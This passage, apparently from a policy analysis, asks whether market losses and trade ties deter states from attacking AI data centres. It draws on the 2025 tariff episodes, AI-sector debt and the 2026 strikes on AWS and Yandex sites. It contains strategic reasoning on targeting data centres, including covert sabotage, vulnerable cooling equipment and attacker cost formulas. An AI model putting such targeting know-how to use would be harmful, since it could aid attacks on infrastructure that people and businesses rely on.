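When share prices fall, households become poorer, including the many Americans whose pension savings follow the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Households may then spend less, and companies find it harder to raise money and may stop hiring. Bonds affect the economy through interest rates. When investors sell a government bond and its price drops, its yield (the return to a new buyer) rises. Lenders base other rates on that yield, including those on credit cards, mortgages and business loans (Jacobson, 2025, *What is the bond market, and why is it so important*).

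Higher yields also raise the government's borrowing costs. According to CBS News' *Why did Trump pause the tariffs?*, the United States spent more than $1 trillion servicing its debt in 2024, about twice as much as in 2020. If yields rose by half a percentage point, interest on a debt of $36 trillion would eventually increase by $180 billion a year, as the Treasury replaced old bonds with new ones.

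Leaders often hear about market losses from people they know. *How fears of a bond market catastrophe convinced Trump to hit pause* (Liptak, Zeleny and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Business executives called the vice president, the Treasury secretary and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Members of Congress took calls from angry constituents. Wiles helped persuade Trump that falling markets were using up political capital he needed for the rest of his agenda.

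Such pressure can prevent an attack only if it comes before the order. Losses that come afterwards can punish the leaders responsible and perhaps discourage a second attack. This timing seriously limits the third premise. A government planning to bomb or sabotage a data centre will usually keep the plan secret, so investors can't react to it and executives can't object. The leaders have only their advisers' forecasts of the market losses, and such forecasts proved too optimistic about the tariffs of April 2025.

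If a government openly threatens a strike, investors have time to respond. But if they think the threat is a bluff, they will keep their shares, and the leader will get little warning of how far prices would fall after a real attack.

### Nvidia's loss in January 2025

On January 27, 2025, a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The Edge Singapore puts the loss at $589 billion, more than twice the previous one-day record for any company in American stock-market history. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lost $20.1 billion that day (Berger, 2025).

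Nvidia lost about a sixth of its value after DeepSeek came close to the leading American models without Nvidia's best chips. Investors began to doubt that developers would need so many of those chips, though no data centre or chip factory had stopped working. That part of the company's value had depended on a belief about AI that one competitor's release could weaken.

The loss was also temporary. Figures in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* imply that Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion at the start of 2026, up from roughly $2.9 trillion just after the fall. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the episode showed sensitivity rather than vulnerability. Investors might take longer to regain confidence after an attack, because rebuilding a data centre takes longer than reassessing an AI model.

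This episode is also a poor guide to which shares an attack would hurt. Nvidia fell because a Chinese developer had succeeded, so an American strike that disabled Chinese developers might raise some American AI shares if investors expected no retaliation. After a Chinese strike on American data centres, Nvidia might sell more chips to replace the destroyed ones, while the data centres' owners and their lenders took the loss.

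Even a record loss gave Nvidia little protection in Washington, which blocked sales of its H20 chip to China less than three months later.

### The bond sale before the tariff pause of April 9, 2025

The American stock market lost more than $6.6 trillion in the two trading days after Trump announced his tariffs on April 2, according to Fortune (2025). The government carried on, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the fall in an interview as the kind of short-term reaction that happens from time to time (Fortune, 2025).

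Investors usually buy US government bonds when shares fall, and at first they did, lowering the ten-year yield from 4.17 to 3.99 percent. The yield then rose to 4.51 percent by April 9, which MUFG's *The Bond Market Has Spoken* (2025) describes as the largest three-day rise since 2001. That afternoon Trump paused the higher tariffs on most countries for 90 days.

Several officials acknowledged that the bond market influenced the tariff pause. Trump told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and had seen people "getting a little queasy". According to Axios' *Why the mighty bond market spooked Trump* (2025), his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said there was no doubt that the bond market had made the decision more urgent. Three people familiar with the decision told Liptak and colleagues that alarm at the Treasury was a central factor, and that Bessent had raised it with Trump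 shortly before the announcement. Stein (2025), a Harvard economist, also had little doubt that worries about bonds drove the pause.

Bessent gave a different explanation in public, saying the pause had been Trump's strategy all along, meant to bring other countries to the negotiating table. This is hard to believe, because Trump's own trade representative was defending the tariffs before Congress when the news broke and seemed not to know about it. Complaints from executives and fellow Republicans probably mattered too, but many of them were complaining about the markets.

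Bond prices had already begun to steady before Trump announced the pause, and Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that an auction of ten-year bonds had met strong demand. He may have decided on the pause earlier in the day, or feared that the selling would resume. Either way, the prospect of a financial crisis seems to have influenced him more than the $6.6 trillion shareholders had already lost.

The rise in yields probably reflected forced selling as well as investors' judgement of the tariffs. Perli (2025), in *Recent Developments in Treasury Market Liquidity and Funding Conditions*, examined trading data as manager of the Federal Reserve's bond portfolio. Some investors had borrowed heavily to bet that yields on long-term government bonds would fall relative to the rates on interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange fixed for variable interest payments. When the bet went wrong, they had to sell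 their bonds quickly. Perli found that trading became more expensive but continued, and that the strain was far less severe than in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Investors might be less exposed in a future crisis, in which case the same political shock would put less pressure on a president.

The retreat also did not extend to China. On the day he paused the other tariffs, Trump raised the rate on Chinese goods to 125 percent, and Fortune (2025) notes that the ten-year yield fell only slightly after his announcement. The Kent Clark Center's *The Treasury Market* reports that the yield was back at almost 4.5 percent on April 11, yet the tariffs on China stayed in force for another month. The bond market helped to end a dispute with dozens of countries, many of them allies, much sooner than the one with China, the main rival.

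Bond investors have forced out other leaders, including the British prime minister Liz Truss in 2022, but over budgets rather than national security. A military crisis might not even raise American yields. If investors bought government bonds for safety, the government could borrow more cheaply after a strike. Yields might still rise if investors expected the loss of Chinese goods to cause inflation, or if China sold its American bonds. In April 2025 the economist Ed Yardeni thought fear of such sales might already be pushing yields up.

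### The share fall of October 10, 2025

The S&P 500 fell 2.7 percent on October 10, 2025, after Trump threatened a large tariff increase in response to China's wider rare earth controls. Kim (2025), in *Wall Street tumbles in its worst day since April*, notes that critics already thought shares were too expensive after a 35 percent rise since April. Shares in AI chip makers fell further, with Nvidia losing 4.9 percent and its competitor AMD 7.7 percent, according to Oninvest's *Worst day since April*. But the ten-year Treasury yield also fell, from 4.14 to 4.05 percent, so the government did not face the rise in borrowing costs that had alarmed it in April.

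Trump then escalated by announcing the additional 100 percent tariff and new limits on software exports after the market had closed, according to UBS's *Renewed US-China trade tensions weigh on markets*. He already knew how investors had reacted to the threat alone.

On Sunday he softened his tone, writing "Don't worry about China, it will all be fine!" (quoted in Ma 2025). The timing suggests that he wanted to calm investors before trading resumed, and on Monday the S&P 500 regained 1.6 percent. But he did not withdraw the tariff, and on Wednesday Bessent said that a falling stock market would not lead the government to negotiate.

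Share prices had largely recovered within days of the first threats, according to Axios' *Trump and China focus less on markets in trade talks* (2025), so they gave Trump little reason to give up the tariff at the end of the month. Chinese concessions are a better explanation. Ma (2025), in *China will make ‘substantial’ purchases of U.S. soybeans*, reports that on October 26 Bessent expected China to buy large amounts of soybeans and avoid the tariff. A few days later China also agreed to suspend its new rare earth controls. The market fall probably affected Trump's statements that weekend more than his final decision.

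Some investors had come to expect such retreats and bought shares whenever a tariff threat lowered prices. If enough investors do this, prices recover before the president backs down, leaving less reason to do so. Investors who had seen several tariff threats abandoned might react just as calmly to a threat against data centres, and sell only after the attack.

Beijing may also misread the president. Quartz cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials were betting on a market fall to make Trump concede. Shehzad Qazi of China Beige Book, a data firm that studies the Chinese economy, told Axios he doubted that Beijing saw the market as a tool in the talks. If the Journal was right, Chinese leaders might discount an American threat, expecting a falling market to stop the president from carrying it out. On October 10, however, Trump went ahead after seeing the market fall.

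### What depends on AI spending in late 2026

Damage to AI infrastructure could now cause far larger market losses than in 2025. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68 percent of the index's value in October 2026. His list is broad and includes eight utilities, but by this measure the market is more concentrated than in any earlier boom he compares except the nineteenth-century railways.

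Much of the construction depends on borrowing. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), a Chinese financial news article, reports that cloud companies and data-centre developers had issued nearly $368 billion in bonds by late October, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025. A wider Federal Reserve measure of debt for the AI build-out exceeds $680 billion. The largest companies also have leases and other commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a Bank of England figure of just over $4 trillion for these companies' potential exposure, including debt and these commitments.

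Even very profitable companies now spend more cash than their operations generate. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a shortfall of $9.1 billion. If lenders became nervous, these companies would have to build less or pay more to borrow.

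The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calculates in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that $9 trillion of spending over five years would need about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue to earn a 10 percent return. He warns that if the investment failed to pay for itself, a major fall in share prices could cause a recession because Americans hold so much of their wealth in technology shares. Markets could therefore crash without any attack, and leaders would then have less to lose by ordering one.

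A rough calculation suggests how much a crash would add to E, the economic loss in the formula for the attacker's choice. Suppose an American strike on China led investors to expect retaliation, and the 41 companies lost a third of their value while other shares held steady. The S&P 500 would fall by about 16 percent. If the companies in the index were together worth twice American GDP, and shareholders spent 3 cents less for every dollar they lost, American spending would fall by about 1 percent of GDP.

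Adding this lost spending to the 1.3 percent that Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig attribute to lost trade raises the V needed to justify the strike from 55 to about 72 percent of a year's GDP. The loss would be larger if companies also stopped building data centres. A president might care about a 16 percent market fall far more than the lost spending implies, because it would be on the news that evening and would anger donors and people close to retirement.

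### Who would lose from an attack on American data centres

If China attacked American data centres, most of the financial loss would fall on Americans. Shareholders would lose first, and then perhaps the pension funds, insurers, banks and private lenders that hold the debt. Foreign investors who own American shares and bonds would lose too, including many in countries China would want to keep neutral.

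Chinese investors have less at stake because their government limits how much money they can move abroad. Chinese companies are more exposed. CSIS counts 286 on American stock exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models. The United States could delist these companies after an attack, although their American shareholders would bear some of the loss. It could also freeze the Chinese government's large holdings of American bonds, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022.

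AI's large share of American markets therefore makes a Chinese threat more frightening but not much more expensive to carry out. It may even make a strike more effective, because American companies now need to borrow part of the money for any rebuilding, and lenders might refuse.

The objection is closer to right about how market losses would affect an American decision to strike. The United States would have to expect Chinese retaliation against American data centres or Taiwan, and its markets depend on both. Ferguson thinks the old threats to destroy TSMC's factories if China seized Taiwan "ring hollow", because those factories give the United States most of its lead in computing power. The factories also support much of the value of the American stock market.

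Covert sabotage would put much less pressure on either government. An unexplained fire at one data centre would lower its owner's share price, but the rest of the market would probably fall only if investors suspected a foreign government and expected more attacks.

### How market losses would reach Beijing

China's leaders face no competitive elections, and they can do more than an American president to limit a fall in the markets. Capital controls make it harder for investors to move money abroad, which weakens the restraint that Gartzke found where governments left capital free to move. State-owned funds also buy shares when prices drop, as Central Huijin did after the tariff shock of April 2025. CSIS describes further support from the central bank, including loans that listed companies can use to buy back shares. These measures can hide the economic damage from investors for a while and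 shift part of the loss to the state, but they do not undo the damage.

Chinese share prices also depend less on AI. At the start of 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. But savers have turned to shares as property has lost value, so a fall in share prices would now hurt more households. Property developers and local governments are still heavily in debt, so they are less able to absorb another shock.

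Chinese leaders would probably feel the loss mainly through unemployment. China relies more on exports than the United States does, and factories that lost their foreign customers would have to lay off workers. The layoffs would take months, and the workers could not vote the government out, though the Communist Party has long worried about mass unemployment. Beijing would have to rely on its economists' forecasts to anticipate the damage. An American president could see some of it in market prices while a strike was still only a threat, so financial markets restrain Washington more than Beijing.

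### Bankers, market signals and war

Historical research suggests that financiers usually oppose war but often fail to prevent it. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner (2007) studied how national financial communities behaved when their countries faced war or an international crisis. He concludes in *What Does Finance Want?*, the opening chapter of his book *Appeasing Bankers*, that they favour caution and are markedly averse to war. His cases include the Spanish-American War of 1898, France and Japan between the world wars, the United States in the early Cold War, and Britain's war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

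Bankers have opposed war in such varied countries and periods that the pattern is unlikely to reflect one unusual group. But they have not always had the power to stop it. The United States fought Spain over its financiers' objections, and Margaret Thatcher sent British forces to the Falklands without the support of bankers who were normally her allies. In Japan, army officers assassinated the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, in 1936 after he tried to limit military spending. Financiers there had lost much of their influence well before the country decided to attack Pearl Harbor.

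Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, tested Gartzke, Li and Boehmer's idea that open capital markets promote peace because leaders can show resolve by accepting market losses. Dafoe and Kelsey chose six crises in which this effect should have been especially likely and easy to observe. They then searched press reports and government documents for signs that the people involved had noticed the market losses and drawn conclusions about resolve.

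A study of six crises concluded that market signals may play a part in major conflicts but probably explain little of the link between open markets and peace. Six cases can't establish how often the effect occurs, but these were chosen to favour it, so finding only a weak effect is good evidence against a large one. Like other studies of crises, this one can't count the crises that leaders avoided for fear of market losses.

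Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a fall in share prices may do little to restrain a leader. The main Moscow share index fell by about a tenth on February 21, 2022, as President Putin prepared to recognise two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent. He invaded three days later despite this loss, and the index fell by about a third in a single day. That fall hurt investors but came too late to prevent the invasion. The authorities then suspended share trading for almost a month, which kept any further losses out of public view.

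AI investors may also be less reliable opponents of a conflict than Kirshner's bankers, because many of them have a direct interest in beating the rival. Ferguson notes that Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year. It campaigns against AI rules partly by arguing that they would help China gain the lead. Such donors would have strong reasons to oppose an attack that put their own data centres at risk, but they might support sabotage that slowed Chinese developers if they thought nobody would trace it.

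## What the attacks on data centres in 2026 show

In March 2026 Iran bombed an American company's data centres in a country that had supplied almost a third of Iran's imports. If the prospect of losing trade deters governments from attacking AI infrastructure, it should have strongly deterred Iran. Russia and Ukraine have also bombed each other's data centres, so there is now some direct evidence of how governments behave when such targets are in range.

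### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel began the war on February 28. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. AWS first reported only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire (404 Media, *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). On March 2, it confirmed the drone strikes. The damage it described included broken structures, lost power and water damage from fighting the fires (quoted in Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

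About 60 AWS services went down in the region. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the services that failed. Customers elsewhere noticed little. AWS divides each region into at least three separate groups of data centres, called zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. But *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones at once, which AWS had not designed its services to withstand.

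Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again later in March, and the company repeated its advice that customers move their work to other parts of the world. On March 31 Iran threatened American technology companies in the Gulf. Iran struck the Bahrain site the next day, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but reporters could not verify this. In July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. AWS's public status page showed no confirmation of that attack (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*).

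Some customers have permanently lost data. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS is replacing the equipment but has not said when it will finish.

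Iran gave a military reason for the attacks. Its Fars news agency said the Guards had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military does use AWS, and runs Anthropic's Claude on it for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted that use.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings held military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to cause economic losses by damaging the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and hurting the technology companies that drive the American stock market. If so, economic ties between the Gulf and the United States gave Iran a reason to attack.

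The damage to Amazon was small relative to its business. AWS had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon kept to its plan to invest about $220 billion that year. Gulf governments, which had counted on data centres to reduce their dependence on oil, had more reason to worry.

### Attacks in Russia and Ukraine

Russia had deliberately attacked data centres from the air before the Gulf strikes, although Kahn describes the Gulf strikes as probably the first such attacks. Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022, according to a Microsoft report cited in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by CEOBS, which studies the environmental effects of war. CEOBS also cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centres by October 17, 2026.

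In early October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. Days later, Ukraine hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building.

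These strikes will have little effect on the global AI race, because Russia is years behind the leaders. But Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace under Western export controls. This supports the earlier argument that withholding chips from a country makes later strikes on its data centres more effective.

Trade could not have restrained Ukraine, which had banned direct trade with Russia in 2022. Russia's nuclear weapons also did not stop Ukraine, which has none, from attacking data centres on Russian territory. But Ukraine was already fighting a full-scale invasion, and a government at peace would have much more to fear from provoking a nuclear power.

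There is less evidence about attacks in peacetime. Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia for an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius in October, but CEOBS thinks the attackers were more likely targeting Starlink satellite equipment there. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects data centres to become targets in conflicts short of war too.

### Iran's trade with the Emirates

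The United Arab Emirates supplied more than 30 percent of Iran's imports in 2024, worth some $21 billion, and bought nearly 13 percent of its exports, worth some $7 billion, according to World Trade Organization figures cited in *UAE halts all trade with Iran after new missile fire in Gulf* (Rising, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts Iran's total trade in goods that year at $125 billion, so the Emirates accounted for more than a fifth of it.

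Much of what Iran bought from the UAE originated in other countries. Dubai's traders re-exported machinery, components and raw materials to Iranian companies, and its banks and exchange houses handled payments that sanctions would otherwise have made difficult. *War tests Iran's Dubai trade lifeline* (Khatinoglu, 2026) reports that Emirati exports to Iran grew from about $5.2 billion in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal, to roughly $23 billion. Few other places had the ports, location and commercial networks to replace Dubai, so Iran was vulnerable as well as sensitive in Keohane and Nye's terms.

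Timothy Ash of Chatham House, a British think tank, says in TRT World's *UAE’s crackdown on Iran's shadow network* that Gulf governments had spent the past decade trying to reduce the risk of conflict through economic engagement with Iran.

Economic interdependence did not delay the attacks, since Iran hit the Emirati data centres on the second day of the war. There is also no sign that it limited them at first. By March 14 Iran had launched 1,600 drones and 294 ballistic missiles at the Emirates, according to Emirati figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Semafor's *The UAE cautiously engages with Iran as strikes decline* (2026) reports that the Emirates received the vast majority of Iran's attacks in the first weeks.

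The Emirates cut off Iranian importers' access to dollars in early March, and container ships stopped sailing from Emirati ports to Iran, but the attacks continued for weeks. Iran may have expected to keep trading with the Emirates while bombing them, underestimating their response as Russia underestimated Europe's in 2022. An analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post thinks Tehran misread the Emirates, which came to see Iranian business networks as a danger to their security.

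The relationship then improved. After April 29 Iran directed only 17 percent of its strikes at the Emirates, and in mid-June senior officials from the two countries agreed on a truce. According to an analysis by the economist Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, summarised in *Iran and the UAE are working together to outlast Trump* (Aris, 2026), more than 50 container ships crossed between the two countries in July, close to the pre-war number, and Iranian importers could again get dollars through Emirati banks. Iran spared Emirati cities and infrastructure while continuing to attack other Gulf states.

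Batmanghelidj attributes the truce to interdependence, because the Emirates needed to protect their oil and tourism industries and Iran needed food and factory supplies. This is the best evidence in the Gulf case that trade can restrain attacks, but other explanations are possible. Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire in April, though Iran fired on the Emirates in early May. There were also reports that the Emirates had paid Iran billions of dollars, which Emirati officials deny, and that they had attacked Iran in March. Semafor found no definitive account of what had changed Iran's behaviour.

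On August 18, during a fragile truce, the Emirates reported two Iranian missiles, which Iran denied firing. The next day they announced that they had suspended all trade with Iran. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, doubted that this was a new policy, because flights and ships were still running. In September, Iranian saffron and pistachios still filled the markets of old Dubai, according to Gulf Times' *Iran's economic ties to Dubai hard to break despite war* (2026).

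As in the trade disputes of 2025, the restraint came after the damage. By the time Iran threatened American technology companies on March 31, the war had already stopped most of its trade with the Emirates, so Iran had little more to lose by carrying out the threat. The truce gave Iran something to lose again, so restoring trade may have restrained it more than the same trade had before the war.

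### Why Iran is a weak test

Iran was already at war with two much stronger countries, whose stated aims included toppling its government. American sanctions had long since cut it off from much of the world economy. Its leaders had less trade to lose than those of a country at peace, and they were fighting for survival. Realists would expect economic loss to matter little in these circumstances.

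Bombing the data centres probably added almost nothing to Iran's economic losses. Iran was also firing on Dubai's airport, ports and energy facilities, and the Emirates would have restricted trade even if Iran had not hit Amazon's data centres. The collapse of trade is therefore evidence about Iran's decision to attack the Emirates at all, but little evidence about its choice of data centres as targets.

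Iran's purpose also differed from the one in the MAIM proposal. It hit commercial cloud sites to disrupt business, punish American companies and perhaps impede military work. A few days of failed payments could serve that purpose, but a state trying to stop superintelligence would have to disable much more computing power for much longer. Amazon's customers could move to other regions, but a frontier developer could move only if it had enough spare processors elsewhere.

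Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. The United States does, but it was already bombing Iran, and Iran could reasonably expect no nuclear response to hitting a few American-owned buildings abroad.

### What applies to the United States and China

Data centres are physically vulnerable everywhere. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, which usually stands in the open. American and Chinese data centres have better air defences than Amazon's did in the Gulf, or are at least farther from the enemy, but neither country can hide them.

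The economic evidence applies less well to the United States and China. If either attacked the other's data centres in peacetime, it would put all trade between them at risk and start a conflict between nuclear powers. Iran's willingness to bomb data centres during a war does not show whether either government would take those risks.

The Gulf case is more relevant if the two countries are already fighting, for instance over Taiwan. If the war had already cost the attacker 8 of the 9 percentage points of economic loss in the original example, the V needed to justify a strike on the rival's data centres would fall from about 183 percent of a year's GDP to 50 percent. The risk of nuclear escalation would probably be higher in such a war and could raise the required V again, but trade would do little to restrain the attacker. Economic ties may therefore do more to prevent a war from starting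 than to prevent attacks on data centres once it has started.

Larger powers might also be able to reach a truce like the one in the Gulf. If each side still needed the other's goods, they could agree to spare some targets and resume some trade while the wider dispute continued. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach if one side believed the data centres it was sparing were about to produce superintelligence.

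### Data centres built abroad

American companies have increasingly looked to the Gulf for cheap energy and investment. President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges. These included Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Iran has threatened the campus by name, and the Emirates are reportedly reviewing the project. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Emirates are also considering underground data centres.

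Building data centres abroad spreads the losses from an attack. The host country loses investment and services, local companies lose data, and foreign lenders may lose money. An attacker that trades with these countries has more to lose than if it hit only its rival. China, for example, buys a lot of oil from the Gulf, and RUSI notes that Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a growing presence there. Beijing would have to consider both before attacking an American data centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

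The Emirates' experience suggests that economic interdependence offers limited protection. They were Iran's largest source of imports and had a reputation for neutrality, yet Iran attacked them almost immediately. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington had made investment in Gulf data centres a test of loyalty and then used them for military purposes. An attacker may see a host that passes this kind of test as siding with the enemy.

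Attacking a rival's data centre abroad also lets a state hurt the rival without bombing its territory. Iran's drones could easily reach Dubai, but not the data centres in Virginia. China has missiles that can reach the United States, but it might expect the Americans to respond more mildly if it attacked a data centre in a third country.

Suppose that, in the original example, attacking a foreign site lowers M from 2 to 1 and E from 9 to 4, after allowing for lost trade with the host. If the strike still removed 30 percent of the danger, the V needed to justify it would fall from about 183 to about 83. But if the rival kept most of its computing power at home and the strike removed only 10 percent of the danger, V would have to exceed 250. In this example, a foreign site is the more tempting target only if destroying it removes more than about 14 percent of the danger. Destroying a few cloud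 centres would remove much less than that, but destroying a campus the size of Stargate UAE might remove enough.

Hosts also have their own interests. The Emirates made themselves safer by reopening trade with Iran while Washington was trying to isolate it. American-owned data centres in the Emirates benefited from that truce, but the United States did not control its terms. In another crisis, a host might protect itself by limiting what an American developer could do there.

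The United States has little reason to bomb the foreign data centres that Chinese developers rent, because it can use chip controls to end their access. China has no comparable legal power over American data centres in the Gulf, so to disable them it would have to pressure the host government or use sabotage or force.
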